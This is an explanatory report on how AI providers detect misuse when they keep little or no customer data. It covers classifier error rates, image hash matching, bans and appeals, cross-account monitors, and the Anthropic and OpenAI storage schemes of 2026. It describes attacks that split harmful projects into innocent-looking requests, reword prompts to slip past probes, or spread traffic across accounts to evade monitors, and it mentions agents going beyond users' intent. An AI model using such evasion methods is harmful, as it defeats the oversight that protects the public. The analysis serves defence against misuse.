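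Checking requests can make a model less useful to legitimate users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers found Fable 5's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when its safeguards intervened. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that in August the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, retrained it and cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

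A mistaken suspension can do more harm than a weaker answer because it can stop a hospital's software. At the invented provider, an innocent account sends 3,000 requests a month and can expect three false flags. Its chance of getting none is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the provider suspended accounts at the first flag, it would suspend about 95% of its innocent customers within a month. One flag is enough to stop a single answer, but suspending a customer requires more evidence, such as flags that add up over time or a second check.

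The second check has to run before the text is deleted. Suppose a slower, more thorough model reviews all 10,450 flagged requests in memory, confirms 95% of the true flags and rejects 95% of the false ones. That leaves about 428 true flags and 500 false ones, so 46% of the remaining flags are correct. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. Two classifiers trained on the same examples will often misclassify the same requests, and the second then adds little. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did, which is a good reason to combine a probe with a classifier.

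Some attacks contain nothing that either check would find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes how testers from Trajectory Labs split a software attack into requests that were each defensive or educational, without naming the target. In four sessions they produced a working attack, after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. The classifiers blocked requests that stated the aim, but Anthropic's policy allowed each separate piece.

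### What a reviewer who can read adds

People cannot review every flag from such a check, even if the provider keeps everything. At three minutes each, 10,450 flags a day would take 522 hours to review, or the full working day of 65 people. The second automated check reduces the number to 928, which six people could review.

The six reviewers can use information that the classifier was not trained to weigh. A request to break into a server looks more legitimate if the same conversation contains a signed contract for a security test. A reviewer may also notice that forty flags in one morning all come from a university course on toxicology, and fix the cause instead of dismissing each flag separately. Without the text, an analyst would see only forty accounts labeled "biology, medium".

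More importantly, reviewers can tell the provider how often its flags are right. The 4.3% above came from invented figures for how much misuse there is and how much of it the check catches. A real provider does not know these figures in advance, and its log of 10,450 flags would look the same whether 450 or 4,500 of them were right. If it can read a random sample of 500 flagged requests and finds that 22 were flagged correctly, it has a usable estimate. Anthropic says one reason it keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days is that the data help it identify and reduce false positives.

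A provider under ZDR has partial substitutes. Its staff can write harmful and harmless prompts, send them through the live system and count the errors. This gives a fair measure of how many known attacks the check catches, but invented harmless prompts are tidier than real ones, so the false-positive rate will look too low. Public collections of real conversations help somewhat. Cunningham and colleagues used one, WildChat, to set the thresholds of their classifiers, but its chats come from a public chatbot, so it probably contains few insurance claims or confidential contracts.

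The provider can also have a language model check a sample of requests. Anthropic measured false alarms on Fable 5.1 by having a language model grade a sample of real requests to find software flaws, then combining the results in a way that protects users' privacy. A provider under ZDR could run such a grader on every hundredth flagged request just before deletion and record only whether it agreed with the classifier. A rise in disagreement after an update would show that something had gone wrong. But nobody could check the grader itself. If both models mistook locksmiths' jargon for evidence of burglary, they would agree every time, and the high agreement rate would hide the error from the provider.

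Customers could fill some of this gap, since they can still read their own records. In the system OpenAI previewed in August 2026, the customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the content behind it. Customers have good reason to share only if they have done nothing wrong, so the shared cases will be mostly false alarms and will make the classifier look less accurate than it is. These cases are still useful for retraining because each one shows a specific mistake the classifier made.

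### Matching known images

Providers can largely avoid the base-rate problem when checking for one kind of harm, images of child sexual abuse. These images tend to circulate as copies, and organisations such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of such material, keep lists of hashes of images that people have already examined. A provider computes the hash of each uploaded image and looks it up in the list, without needing to possess the originals.

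An exact hash matches only an identical file. If somebody saves the picture at slightly lower quality, the hash changes completely. Providers therefore also use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when the picture looks nearly the same. A simple one works like this:

1. Shrink the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down.
2. In each row, compare each square with its right-hand neighbour. Write 1 if the left one is brighter and 0 otherwise.
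3. Join the eight results from each of the eight rows into a hash of 64 bits.

Resizing or compressing a photo rarely changes which of two areas is brighter, so a copy might differ from the original in three bits. Two unrelated photos differ in about 32. The provider might count a difference of up to ten bits as a match. A higher limit catches more heavily edited copies, but also more innocent photos with a similar layout. Cropping or mirroring the photo defeats this simple version. PhotoDNA, a widely used system from Microsoft, tolerates more changes.

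Perceptual hashes must preserve some information about the picture, so they do not belong in a content-free log. In *Inverting PhotoDNA*, Athalye (2021) trained a neural network that turned PhotoDNA hashes back into recognisable thumbnails. A provider should delete the hash of every image that does not match.

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company sent NCMEC 15,079 reports from January to June 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, or 84%. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new abuse images, which are not on any list, and 193 concerned other conduct such as grooming. These categories do not account for the remaining 254 reports. Because the figures count only reports, they do not measure how many new images the classifier missed.

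The new-image classifier produces false positives like any other classifier, and these can be terrible for the person accused. *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (Hill, 2022) describes how Google's system flagged a San Francisco father's photo of his son's infection. The police investigated and cleared the father, but Google refused to restore his account.

This is one reason providers keep flagged images even for customers with ZDR. US law requires them to report apparent abuse material, and a person needs to look at the image before the provider accuses anyone. The police then need the image itself, because it may help them identify a child and a label would give them almost nothing to investigate. OpenAI keeps images for manual review and reporting, and AWS may store flagged input or output only to determine whether it is abuse material. AWS may also block the request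 and return an error. The exception is narrow, since it covers a type of content that almost no legitimate customer sends, but a provider with such checks cannot truthfully promise that its staff will never see customers' content.

### Apple's plan to match on the phone

In August 2021, Apple announced a system that would check customers' photos for known abuse images without letting the company see their other pictures. An iPhone would compute a perceptual hash of each photo on its way to iCloud, Apple's storage service, and compare it with a list, stored on the phone, of hashes of known abuse images. Cryptography would hide the result from both the phone's owner and Apple until an account had about 30 matches. Apple's staff could then view small copies of the matching photos and report the account to NCMEC. The threshold guarded against false alarms, since a few innocent photos might match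 by accident but 30 in one account almost certainly would not. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

That estimate applied only if nobody was trying to cause false matches. Within two weeks, researchers had extracted the hash function from Apple's software and produced two different pictures with the same hash. An attacker could in principle send someone harmless-looking pictures that matched the list. Apple responded that a second, secret hash on its servers would filter these out before anyone reviewed them.

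Apple had no comparable technical answer to the larger objection, which was that phone owners could not tell what was on the list and the same software would work just as well with political cartoons or photos of a protest. Apple promised to refuse any government that asked for such additions, and to use only hashes supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries. More than 90 civil-society groups asked it to drop the plan anyway. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. Heat Initiative, a group that wanted the plan back, complained that known abuse images would stay in iCloud undetected. In a 2023 letter to the group, Apple argued that scanning private data would give thieves new targets and open the way to wider surveillance.

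An AI provider is in a different position because it already receives the image for processing, so a check on its servers reveals nothing new to it. But who controls the list still matters whenever the customer can't see the automated checks. A customer that accepts a check for cyberattacks has no simple way to know whether the provider has since added one for, say, mentions of a competitor.

### Why matching does little for text

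The harm in an abuse image comes from that particular picture, which people trade as copies, whereas a harmful request is an idea that anyone can reword. Changing one letter of the request changes its exact hash. Comparing short runs of words, or embeddings, will find a lightly edited copy, but a translated or thoroughly reworded prompt may share no phrase with the original. The model's answers also vary, even to the same prompt.

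Rewording also weakens classifiers that judge meaning. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model turn attack prompts into stories, the probe they selected missed 42.5% of the stories, compared with 8.6% of the plain versions. A list of hashes would have missed nearly all of the stories.

Matching still works for text that people copy exactly, such as a jailbreak prompt from a web forum or the code of a known virus. A provider could check for such passages while the request is in memory and record "known jailbreak 212" in the log. Unlike a classifier's score, this label lets an analyst look up the jailbreak and read exactly what the customer sent, without the provider storing the customer's copy.

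### Bans and appeals

Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 give some idea of how many errors large-scale enforcement produces. The company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals, and overturned 42,000 bans. If no ban was appealed more than once, about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, and about 10.6% of the appeals succeeded.

The true number of mistakes could be much higher than 42,000. If people who did not appeal were as likely to be innocent as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. That is probably too high, because someone who was wrongly banned has more reason to appeal than someone who has opened a thousand fake accounts. Anthropic may also have granted some appeals to give users a second chance, not because the ban was a mistake. It reports one total for all its rules, including the rule on which countries it serves, so nobody outside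 the company can tell how many of these bans were based on a classifier's judgement of a conversation.

These figures come mostly from services where Anthropic keeps content for at least a while, so a reviewer who doubts a ban can usually open the conversation. No provider has published appeal figures for ZDR customers alone, and a reviewer handling their appeals would start with far less information.

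Suppose account 48210, from the log entry for 3 December, appeals. The entry reads "cyber attack, high", with a score between 0.9 and 1.0, and the customer says it was testing its own network. If the customer has kept the exchange, it can send the provider a copy along with the contract for the test. The provider can then check that the copy's length and tool calls match the entry, and that misuse check 14, the version that ran that night, gives it a similar score. The provider can only rerun that version if it keeps its old classifiers. A copy that scores 0.02 is plainly not what the customer sent. A score of 0.94 doesn't prove the copy is genuine, because many texts have the same length and score, and the customer could have written one afterwards to match.

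If the customer has no copy, the reviewer can only consider how reliable the label is. With the figures above, a single flag is wrong about 96% of the time, so on that evidence alone the provider should restore the account. But that figure is an average, and high scores for cyberattacks may be right far more often than low scores for fraud. The provider can find this out only from cases in which someone read the content. It should collect such cases from test accounts and from customers who agree to share their content, and record each label's error rate before using that label to suspend anyone.

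The provider can also avoid basing a suspension on the label. When AWS detects a possible violation, it may email the customer to ask how they use the service, and it may suspend customers who do not respond or who break its rules. A customer can answer without sharing any prompts, and both sides can see if the customer refuses to answer. But a dishonest customer can give a plausible answer, and the provider will have no text to check it against.

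## Finding misuse spread over many requests and accounts

A check that reads one request at a time cannot find harm that no single request contains. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed the deception or the charges to customers.

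An attacker can also divide a harmful project into tasks that honest people ask for every day. Sometimes the problem is the number of answers. Selling one well-reasoned answer is the provider's normal business, but a competitor that collects millions can train its own model on them.

### Clues in the threat reports

The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, a programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group's software split the work into small technical tasks for separate Claude agents, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

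Some of the clues were metadata. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could type. Far more data went in than text came out, which suggested that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader. A content-free log of times and token counts would preserve both clues. But Anthropic cites them as evidence that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, not as the reason it detected the campaign. It says only that the "sustained nature of the attack" triggered detection, and does not name the signal.

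The tasks and the false story about security firms were visible only in the content. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign and warned affected organisations. From metadata alone, it might have noticed some accounts behaving strangely, but it would have struggled to work out whom to warn.

Metadata is more useful against unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains a model on the answers of another company's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic traced the accounts to the companies through network addresses, other request metadata and technical infrastructure. Accounts linked to DeepSeek, one of the three, also shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing. MiniMax, another of the three, moved nearly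 half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A log of times and model versions would show such a shift.

The content of the prompts showed their purpose. Variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow skill, and in some prompts DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Without the text, Anthropic could still have seen that the accounts were connected, but it would have had more trouble telling distillation from ordinary unauthorised resale.

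In another case, a platform gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, and used a ZDR service to hide their content. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter a virus, and the application named a military research institute. Anthropic does not say whether this request came through the ZDR service. The request's subject and the institute's name came from content, while the platform's disguised network route was metadata. Anthropic learned more because the platform's developers also used Claude through accounts outside the ZDR service, where they discussed their customers. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

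The table covers other cases from the same report. Proxies are relay computers that disguise where a request comes from.

| Case | Metadata clues | Content clues | What raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktivist who attacked European political groups for a month with stolen credentials | Not stated; requests were mixed with the owners' own | Targets and methods | Not stated |
| Fake-news operator in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts | Not stated | Invented stories, made in batches of fixed size | "Internal investigations" |
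| Dating apps with AI personas | Most accounts tied to known proxy networks | Instructions to the personas | Not stated |
| Reseller with over a dozen customers, one of whom sought funding for pox virus research | Random email address; proxies shared with banned accounts | The grant application | Not stated |
| Political posts in Kenya disguised as spontaneous | None reported | Requests for batches of exactly 50 posts | A tip from OpenAI |
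| Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic | None reported | Talking points and staff contracts | A tip from an investigative group |

Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, and it had content to investigate them with on most of its services. We therefore cannot infer from them how many it would have found without content. We cannot infer this from its broader figures either. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and investigations, but does not say how many it found through each.

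Even a provider that keeps everything sees only part of a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers seldom stay on one platform and may use different AI models for different steps.

### Linking accounts without the text

Payment details are among the strongest evidence in a content-free log that accounts are linked, because a new card takes more effort to get than a new email address. The provider can use a secret key to compute a code from the card number, as it does for network addresses, then log only the code and look for accounts that share it. Network addresses are weaker evidence, because a whole office may share one and an attacker can use proxies. Timing can add evidence if several accounts start, pause and switch models together.

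These codes link entries only while the secret key stays the same. If the provider changes the key every month, the same card gets a new code in January and nobody can connect it to December's entries. This limits how long the provider can track its customers, but it also helps an attacker who spreads misuse over several months.

Links also reveal business secrets. Two companies that suddenly start paying with the same card, for example, may be about to merge. Many links also have innocent explanations. A hundred customers of one legitimate reseller might share its payment account and network address, so a provider that banned every linked account would cut off all of them because one misused the service. Links are better for deciding which accounts to examine together than for judging which ones are involved in misuse.

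Stolen credentials leave different traces. A customer's software identifies itself with an API key, which works like a password. Suppose a key has been used from the same two servers for a year, always during office hours, and is then used from a third server at night with ten times the usual traffic. The provider can ask the owner about this without reading any prompts. The owner may also notice an unexpected bill.

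These signs are less clear when the thief keeps to the owner's usual pattern. The hacktivist in the table deliberately mixed traffic from the stolen keys with the owners' own traffic. In another case Anthropic describes, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks. A high request rate is weak evidence by itself, because many honest customers run software that sends requests day and night.

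### Adding up weak signals

The provider can also add up its classifiers' results for each account. Suppose the invented provider has a weak check that flags 5% of ordinary requests and 30% of misuse requests. The check is nearly worthless on single requests, because each day it would flag about 500,000 ordinary requests and 150 of the 500 misuse requests.

Now suppose the provider counts the hits on each account and flags any account with 15 or more in its 100 daily requests. An ordinary account averages five hits. If each request has the same chance of a hit, independently of the others, the chance of reaching 15 is

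P(X ≥ 15) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00014

where the sum runs over every k from 15 to 100, and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 100. With 100,000 accounts, about 14 ordinary ones get flagged each day.

A misused account sends 50 misuse requests and 50 ordinary ones, so it averages 15 + 2.5 = 17.5 hits. It has about an 80% chance of reaching 15 hits, so the provider flags about eight of the ten misused accounts. More than a third of the flagged accounts are being misused, whereas only 4.3% of the flags were right when a far better check judged each request alone. To flag accounts this way, the provider needs only one number per account and doesn't need any text.

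The method fails if attackers spread their requests across accounts. Suppose each of the ten attackers divides the same 50 daily requests among ten accounts, and each account also sends 95 ordinary requests. The table shows the effect. Its last row, discussed below, assumes that 200 of the provider's customers are security firms.

| Type of account | Average hits in 100 requests | Chance of a flag each day | Accounts flagged each day |
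|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 0.014% | 14 of about 100,000 |
| Misused, 50 misuse requests | 17.5 | 80% | 8 of 10 |
| Misused, 5 misuse requests | 6.25 | 0.1% | 0.1 of 100 |
| Legitimate security firm | 20 | 92% | 184 of 200 |

The provider would now catch one misused account every ten days, among about 140 innocent ones.

Linking the accounts can restore detection. If the attacker opened the ten accounts for this purpose and sends nothing else through them, the provider can pool their 50 requests and flag any group with ten or more hits. This rule would catch the attacker's group on 96% of days, while 50 ordinary requests would produce that many hits only about 16 times in 100,000. Pooling helps much less if the accounts belong to real customers, because their 950 ordinary requests produce about 48 hits, which largely hide the attacker's 15.

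Counting hits over a longer period also seems to help. Over 30 days, an ordinary account would average 150 hits, and one with five misuse requests a day would average 187.5. A threshold of 196 hits would flag about 27 of the 100 misused accounts and about 13 ordinary ones. Each attacker would have a 95% chance of losing at least one account.

These results assume that all ordinary accounts trigger the check at the same rate, but real customers vary. Flagging accounts by monthly total means telling a hit rate of 6.25% from one of 5%, so a chemistry supplier whose legitimate requests trigger the check 7% of the time would average 210 hits a month and be flagged in most months.

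Even the daily rule wrongly flags legitimate security firms. Their staff ask about break-ins and malware all day, so the check might fire on 20% of their requests. The 200 security firms would then cause 184 false flags a day, 13 times as many as all the other innocent customers. The share of correct flags would fall to about 4%, no better than with the single-request check. Requests from one customer also aren't independent. If a company's software puts the same opening text before every prompt and that text triggers the check, the account can go from five hits to 100 overnight.

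The provider can compare each account with its own past activity or with the accounts of similar businesses. But a new account has no history, and an attacker can claim to run a similar business. The spies in the 2025 campaign posed as security testers for a similar reason. The provider would have to verify such claims before raising the threshold, for instance by checking company records and client contracts.

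### Tests of monitors that remember

Researchers have begun to measure how much it helps to remember earlier requests. The most detailed comparison comes from Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They mixed simulated cyberattacks into ten or a hundred times as many harmless conversations, and compared an ordinary monitor, which judges one conversation at a time, with one that works across accounts:

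1. An ordinary monitor gives each conversation a score for suspicion.
2. The system computes an embedding of the conversation and adds it to a cluster of similar ones, from any account.
3. The system adds up the highest scores in each cluster.
4. If the total passes a threshold, or the new conversation is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads related conversations together and decides whether to block the request.

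The ordinary monitor caught nearly all attacks that stayed within one conversation, but only about 20% of attacks spread over separate conversations. The monitor with a memory caught spread-out attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt on several accounts.

The advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew. In the larger test, roughly one conversation in a hundred was harmful. At the invented provider, one request in 20,000 is harmful, so the same monitor would have to find much rarer cases.

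The design also depends on content. The scores and their totals could go in a content-free log, but the embeddings reveal much of the text, and the final step needs the conversations themselves. A ZDR provider could group accounts by payment card or network address instead, but it would then miss attackers whose accounts share only a target, and no model could read the flagged accounts' conversations together. Brown and colleagues did not measure how much misuse the design would still detect with these changes.

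Other studies reach different conclusions about how much a monitor needs to remember. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, while one that tracked the build-up of suspicion caught it. This favours a content-free log, because a running record of suspicion takes up much less space than the conversations.

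*Magnet* (2026) is less encouraging. It finds that methods that compress a user's history along a single dimension can lose the relevant signal when the user adds noisy content. It recommends tracking what the user has gradually got the system to produce, whatever the user's apparent intent. A single total of suspicion scores can fail in the same way. Keeping a separate total for each category of harm would preserve more of the pattern but also reveal more about the customer's work.

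Even a monitor that keeps the text of a user's separate conversations can fail to detect misuse spread across them. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that looked for clusters of harmful requests from the same user. The monitor reduced misuse, but attackers who split up their tasks still often got past it.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that remembering earlier requests is not enough if the provider cannot link an attacker's accounts at all. They recommend measures such as reliable identity checks or a cost for each new identity. New accounts currently seem cheap. Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and reports that such networks replace banned accounts with new ones.

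### What encrypted messaging services have learned

Messaging companies have faced a similar problem for longer. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company has to fight abuse without seeing the text. Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, surveyed online services about how they do this. In the spring of 2021 she sent questions to 58 people connected with more than 50 organisations, and she analysed answers from 13 people at 11 organisations. Their services ranged from a website with about 2,000 monthly users to WhatsApp, with about two billion. Some used end-to-end encryption and others could read everything.

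She asked which of three methods was most useful for detecting each of 12 kinds of abuse. The table gives the number of respondents who chose each method. The rows don't add up to 13 because some people did not know, did not answer or found the question irrelevant to their service.

| Kind of abuse | Scanning content | Metadata | Reports from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse images | 7 | 0 | 2 |
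| Grooming and other child exploitation | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Phishing and malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bots and fake accounts | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| False information | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Harassment and threats | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Terrorism | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Pornography | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Copyright and similar violations | 1 | 0 | 5 |

User reports ranked first for nine of the 12 kinds of abuse and tied for first for two more. Scanning ranked clearly first only for images of child abuse. Metadata tied for first for spam but never ranked first alone. Nine of the 13 respondents said their service used metadata to fight abuse. All nine used it against spam and bots, relying on network addresses, account names and the rate of activity.

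The survey measured opinions, not how much abuse each method caught. The sample was small and leaned towards large American companies where Pfefferkorn or her supervisor had contacts, and she did not define "most useful" for the respondents. Still, these companies had practical experience of several methods, and even the nine that scanned content chose another method more often than scanning for most kinds of abuse.

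The main finding does not apply well to AI. The recipient of a threatening message has a reason to report it, but when someone asks a model for help with a crime, there is no human recipient to report the request. An AI provider therefore cannot use user reports, the method that worked best for most kinds of abuse, and has to rely on metadata, which the respondents rated much lower.

The findings on spam and bots apply better here because spam and bots, like distillation and unauthorised resale, need many accounts and a lot of traffic. Unlike an encrypted messaging service, an AI provider can also check the text before deleting it.

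Other people can partly replace the missing recipient. A customer's administrator can report a stolen key, and a company that was attacked can report when the attack happened. Other providers and journalists can pass on what they find, as they did in the Kenyan and Central African cases. The people who chatted with the fake dating profiles could have complained, but they did not know Claude was writing the messages and would probably have contacted the app or the store that sold it. An AI provider could give app stores and fraud hotlines a direct way to forward such complaints, with the name of the app and the time of the conversation, so that the provider can look for the account in its log.

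## Leaving the content with the customer

Monitors that connect many requests work best when they can read related conversations together, so somebody has to store those conversations. In June 2026, Anthropic decided to keep conversations with its strongest models, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had both begun offering another arrangement, in which the customer stores the text and automated checks read it there.

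### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The rule took effect on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, it applies to models that are a substantial step up from earlier ones in areas such as cybersecurity and scientific reasoning. For these models, Anthropic or the cloud company selling access keeps every prompt and answer for at least 30 days. By November the rule covered six models, and zero data retention (ZDR) continued for all the others.

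Anthropic let customers limit how much of their work the rule affected by turning on retention for one workspace, a part of an account with its own settings, and keeping ZDR in the rest. For example, a hospital could try Fable 5 on published research in one workspace and process patient records with an older model in another.

Only a few approved reviewers can open the stored conversations. Anthropic gives automated flagging as one reason for opening a conversation but does not list the others. A tamper-proof log records the reviewers' access, and they cannot suppress or change its entries. The log deters a curious employee only if somebody else reads it. In its description of the rule, Anthropic does not say who does. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and audit logs that show access to their data.

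Besides attacks spread over many requests, Anthropic wanted to catch thieves who use a customer's stolen credentials. Anthropic wrote in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that these thieves are hard to notice without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. The company also said that it did not want the data for training and had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

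### The dispute from June to December

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the data retention rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private questions, also did not run its verified tests on the model because it would have had to let Anthropic store those questions.

Some Amazon customers also objected that they had to turn on a setting that shared data with Anthropic to use the new models. They had chosen Bedrock because their data never left Amazon's cloud. InfoQ (2026) reported that the models were available on Bedrock for only three days. On 12 June, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw them from all users, citing a US export control directive. Fable 5 later returned. According to IT Brief Australia, from Fable 5.1 onwards Amazon's staff may review the stored text, and Bedrock does not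 pass it to Anthropic.

Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, it wrote that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not do the same. It still considered the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

OpenAI took a different approach. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that finds patterns across conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was changing its own policy. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers can keep the stored conversations in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important.

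Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR, and later added Fable 5.2. The offer covers only a customer's internal business applications, though some companies that build products on Claude may extend it to their own business clients. Anthropic can withdraw it, including in response to misuse. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) described the change as backing away from the rule. The Stack stressed that customers would still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor. Both descriptions are accurate, because eligible customers don't have to store data during the transition but will have to afterwards.

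Both systems are now in use, though neither has reached every customer. OpenAI began rolling out its system to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper that month, and its documentation now refers customers to an appendix of that paper. Anthropic's system entered public beta in late November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 24 November 2026).

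### How OpenAI's system works

Suppose an insurer uses OpenAI's models with ZDR and Private Safety Processing. Convective and OpenAI describe the following steps:

1. Classifiers check each request in memory, as they already do under ZDR.
2. If a classifier refers an exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer. It writes them to storage that the insurer rents from Amazon or Microsoft, where they expire after 30 days.
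3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record's location, but no copy. The insurer must not set its storage to delete the records early.
4. Automated systems examine related exchanges together.
5. If they find a risk, the insurer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only a category and a severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.
6. The insurer investigates using its own records. It can show OpenAI the relevant text if it wants to appeal or explain.

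If the insurer adds its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone cannot unlock a record. The exception for apparent child abuse images still applies.

OpenAI has also developed a version, called Private Retention, in which it stores the content itself. It can impose this on a particular customer when it withdraws ZDR from a model. OpenAI then keeps the text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no person reviews it unless the law requires it.

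Storing only referred and sampled exchanges keeps the store small but limits what the later review can find. Suppose the invented provider's first check refers 5% of ordinary requests, and a sampling rule adds 1% of the rest. The store then receives about 6% of ordinary traffic, or about 180 of an average account's 3,000 monthly requests. If an attacker disguises five crucial requests so well that the check treats them as ordinary, there is only about a 3% chance that the store receives at least two of them. With fewer than two, the review has no related requests to connect. A disguised campaign of 50 requests a day would leave about 90 records in a month, which might be enough to reveal it. OpenAI's actual rates could be much higher or lower.

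### How Anthropic's system works

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards stores the customer's prompts and answers in a cloud account that the customer controls. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies after the transfer. The customer sets the access rules, keeps the audit log and can encrypt the data with its own keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, such as by breaking into an internal database.

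When the systems find a pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects the report from storage or through an API, and can import it into its existing software for tracking security alerts. The team then investigates using the conversations in its own account.

Who runs the checks depends on where the customer buys access. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs them and the data stay within its environment. In late November, support for Microsoft's service was still to come. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers pay their cloud company for storage and for each time data are read or moved. Storage would cost very little for an average account at the invented provider, where a month of exchanges takes up about 36 megabytes if each has 3,000 tokens. An agent that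 rereads a large collection of documents at every step could produce far more data.

Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer that wants all three protections has to choose all three.

| | June rule | OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where stored content sits | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's cloud storage | In the customer's cloud storage |
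| What the store holds | All prompts and answers | Referred and sampled exchanges | Prompts and answers |
| How long | At least 30 days; longer if flagged | 30 days | A rolling window, reportedly 30 days |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company; eligible customers can add their own | OpenAI, plus the customer if it adds a key | The customer |
| What automated checks read | Stored conversations, together | Related exchanges, together | Stored traffic, across sessions and accounts |
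| Who gets the alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer |
| What the provider learns | The flag and, after review, the text | Category and severity | Not specified in the announcement |
| Who may read the text | Approved reviewers | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer |

Anthropic's announcement says that flags go directly to the customer, but not whether Anthropic also receives a copy. Anthropic keeps the results of its ordinary classifiers under ZDR, so it would know if one of them flagged a request. But if it learns nothing about patterns across requests, it depends on the customer to act on the most serious findings.

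### What the customer has to trust

Both systems prevent the provider's staff from reading the text, but software still has to decrypt and read it. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you", according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The article argues that this promise is weaker than that of a system the provider cannot access at all.

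The customer's own key still protects the files if someone steals them. With most cloud services, the customer can also see each use of the key in an audit log and withdraw permission, although the provider could then refuse to serve the model. But the audit log shows only that the software opened a record, not what it did with the text. A category and a severity reveal very little, but the customer has to trust that the software returns nothing else, including after updates.

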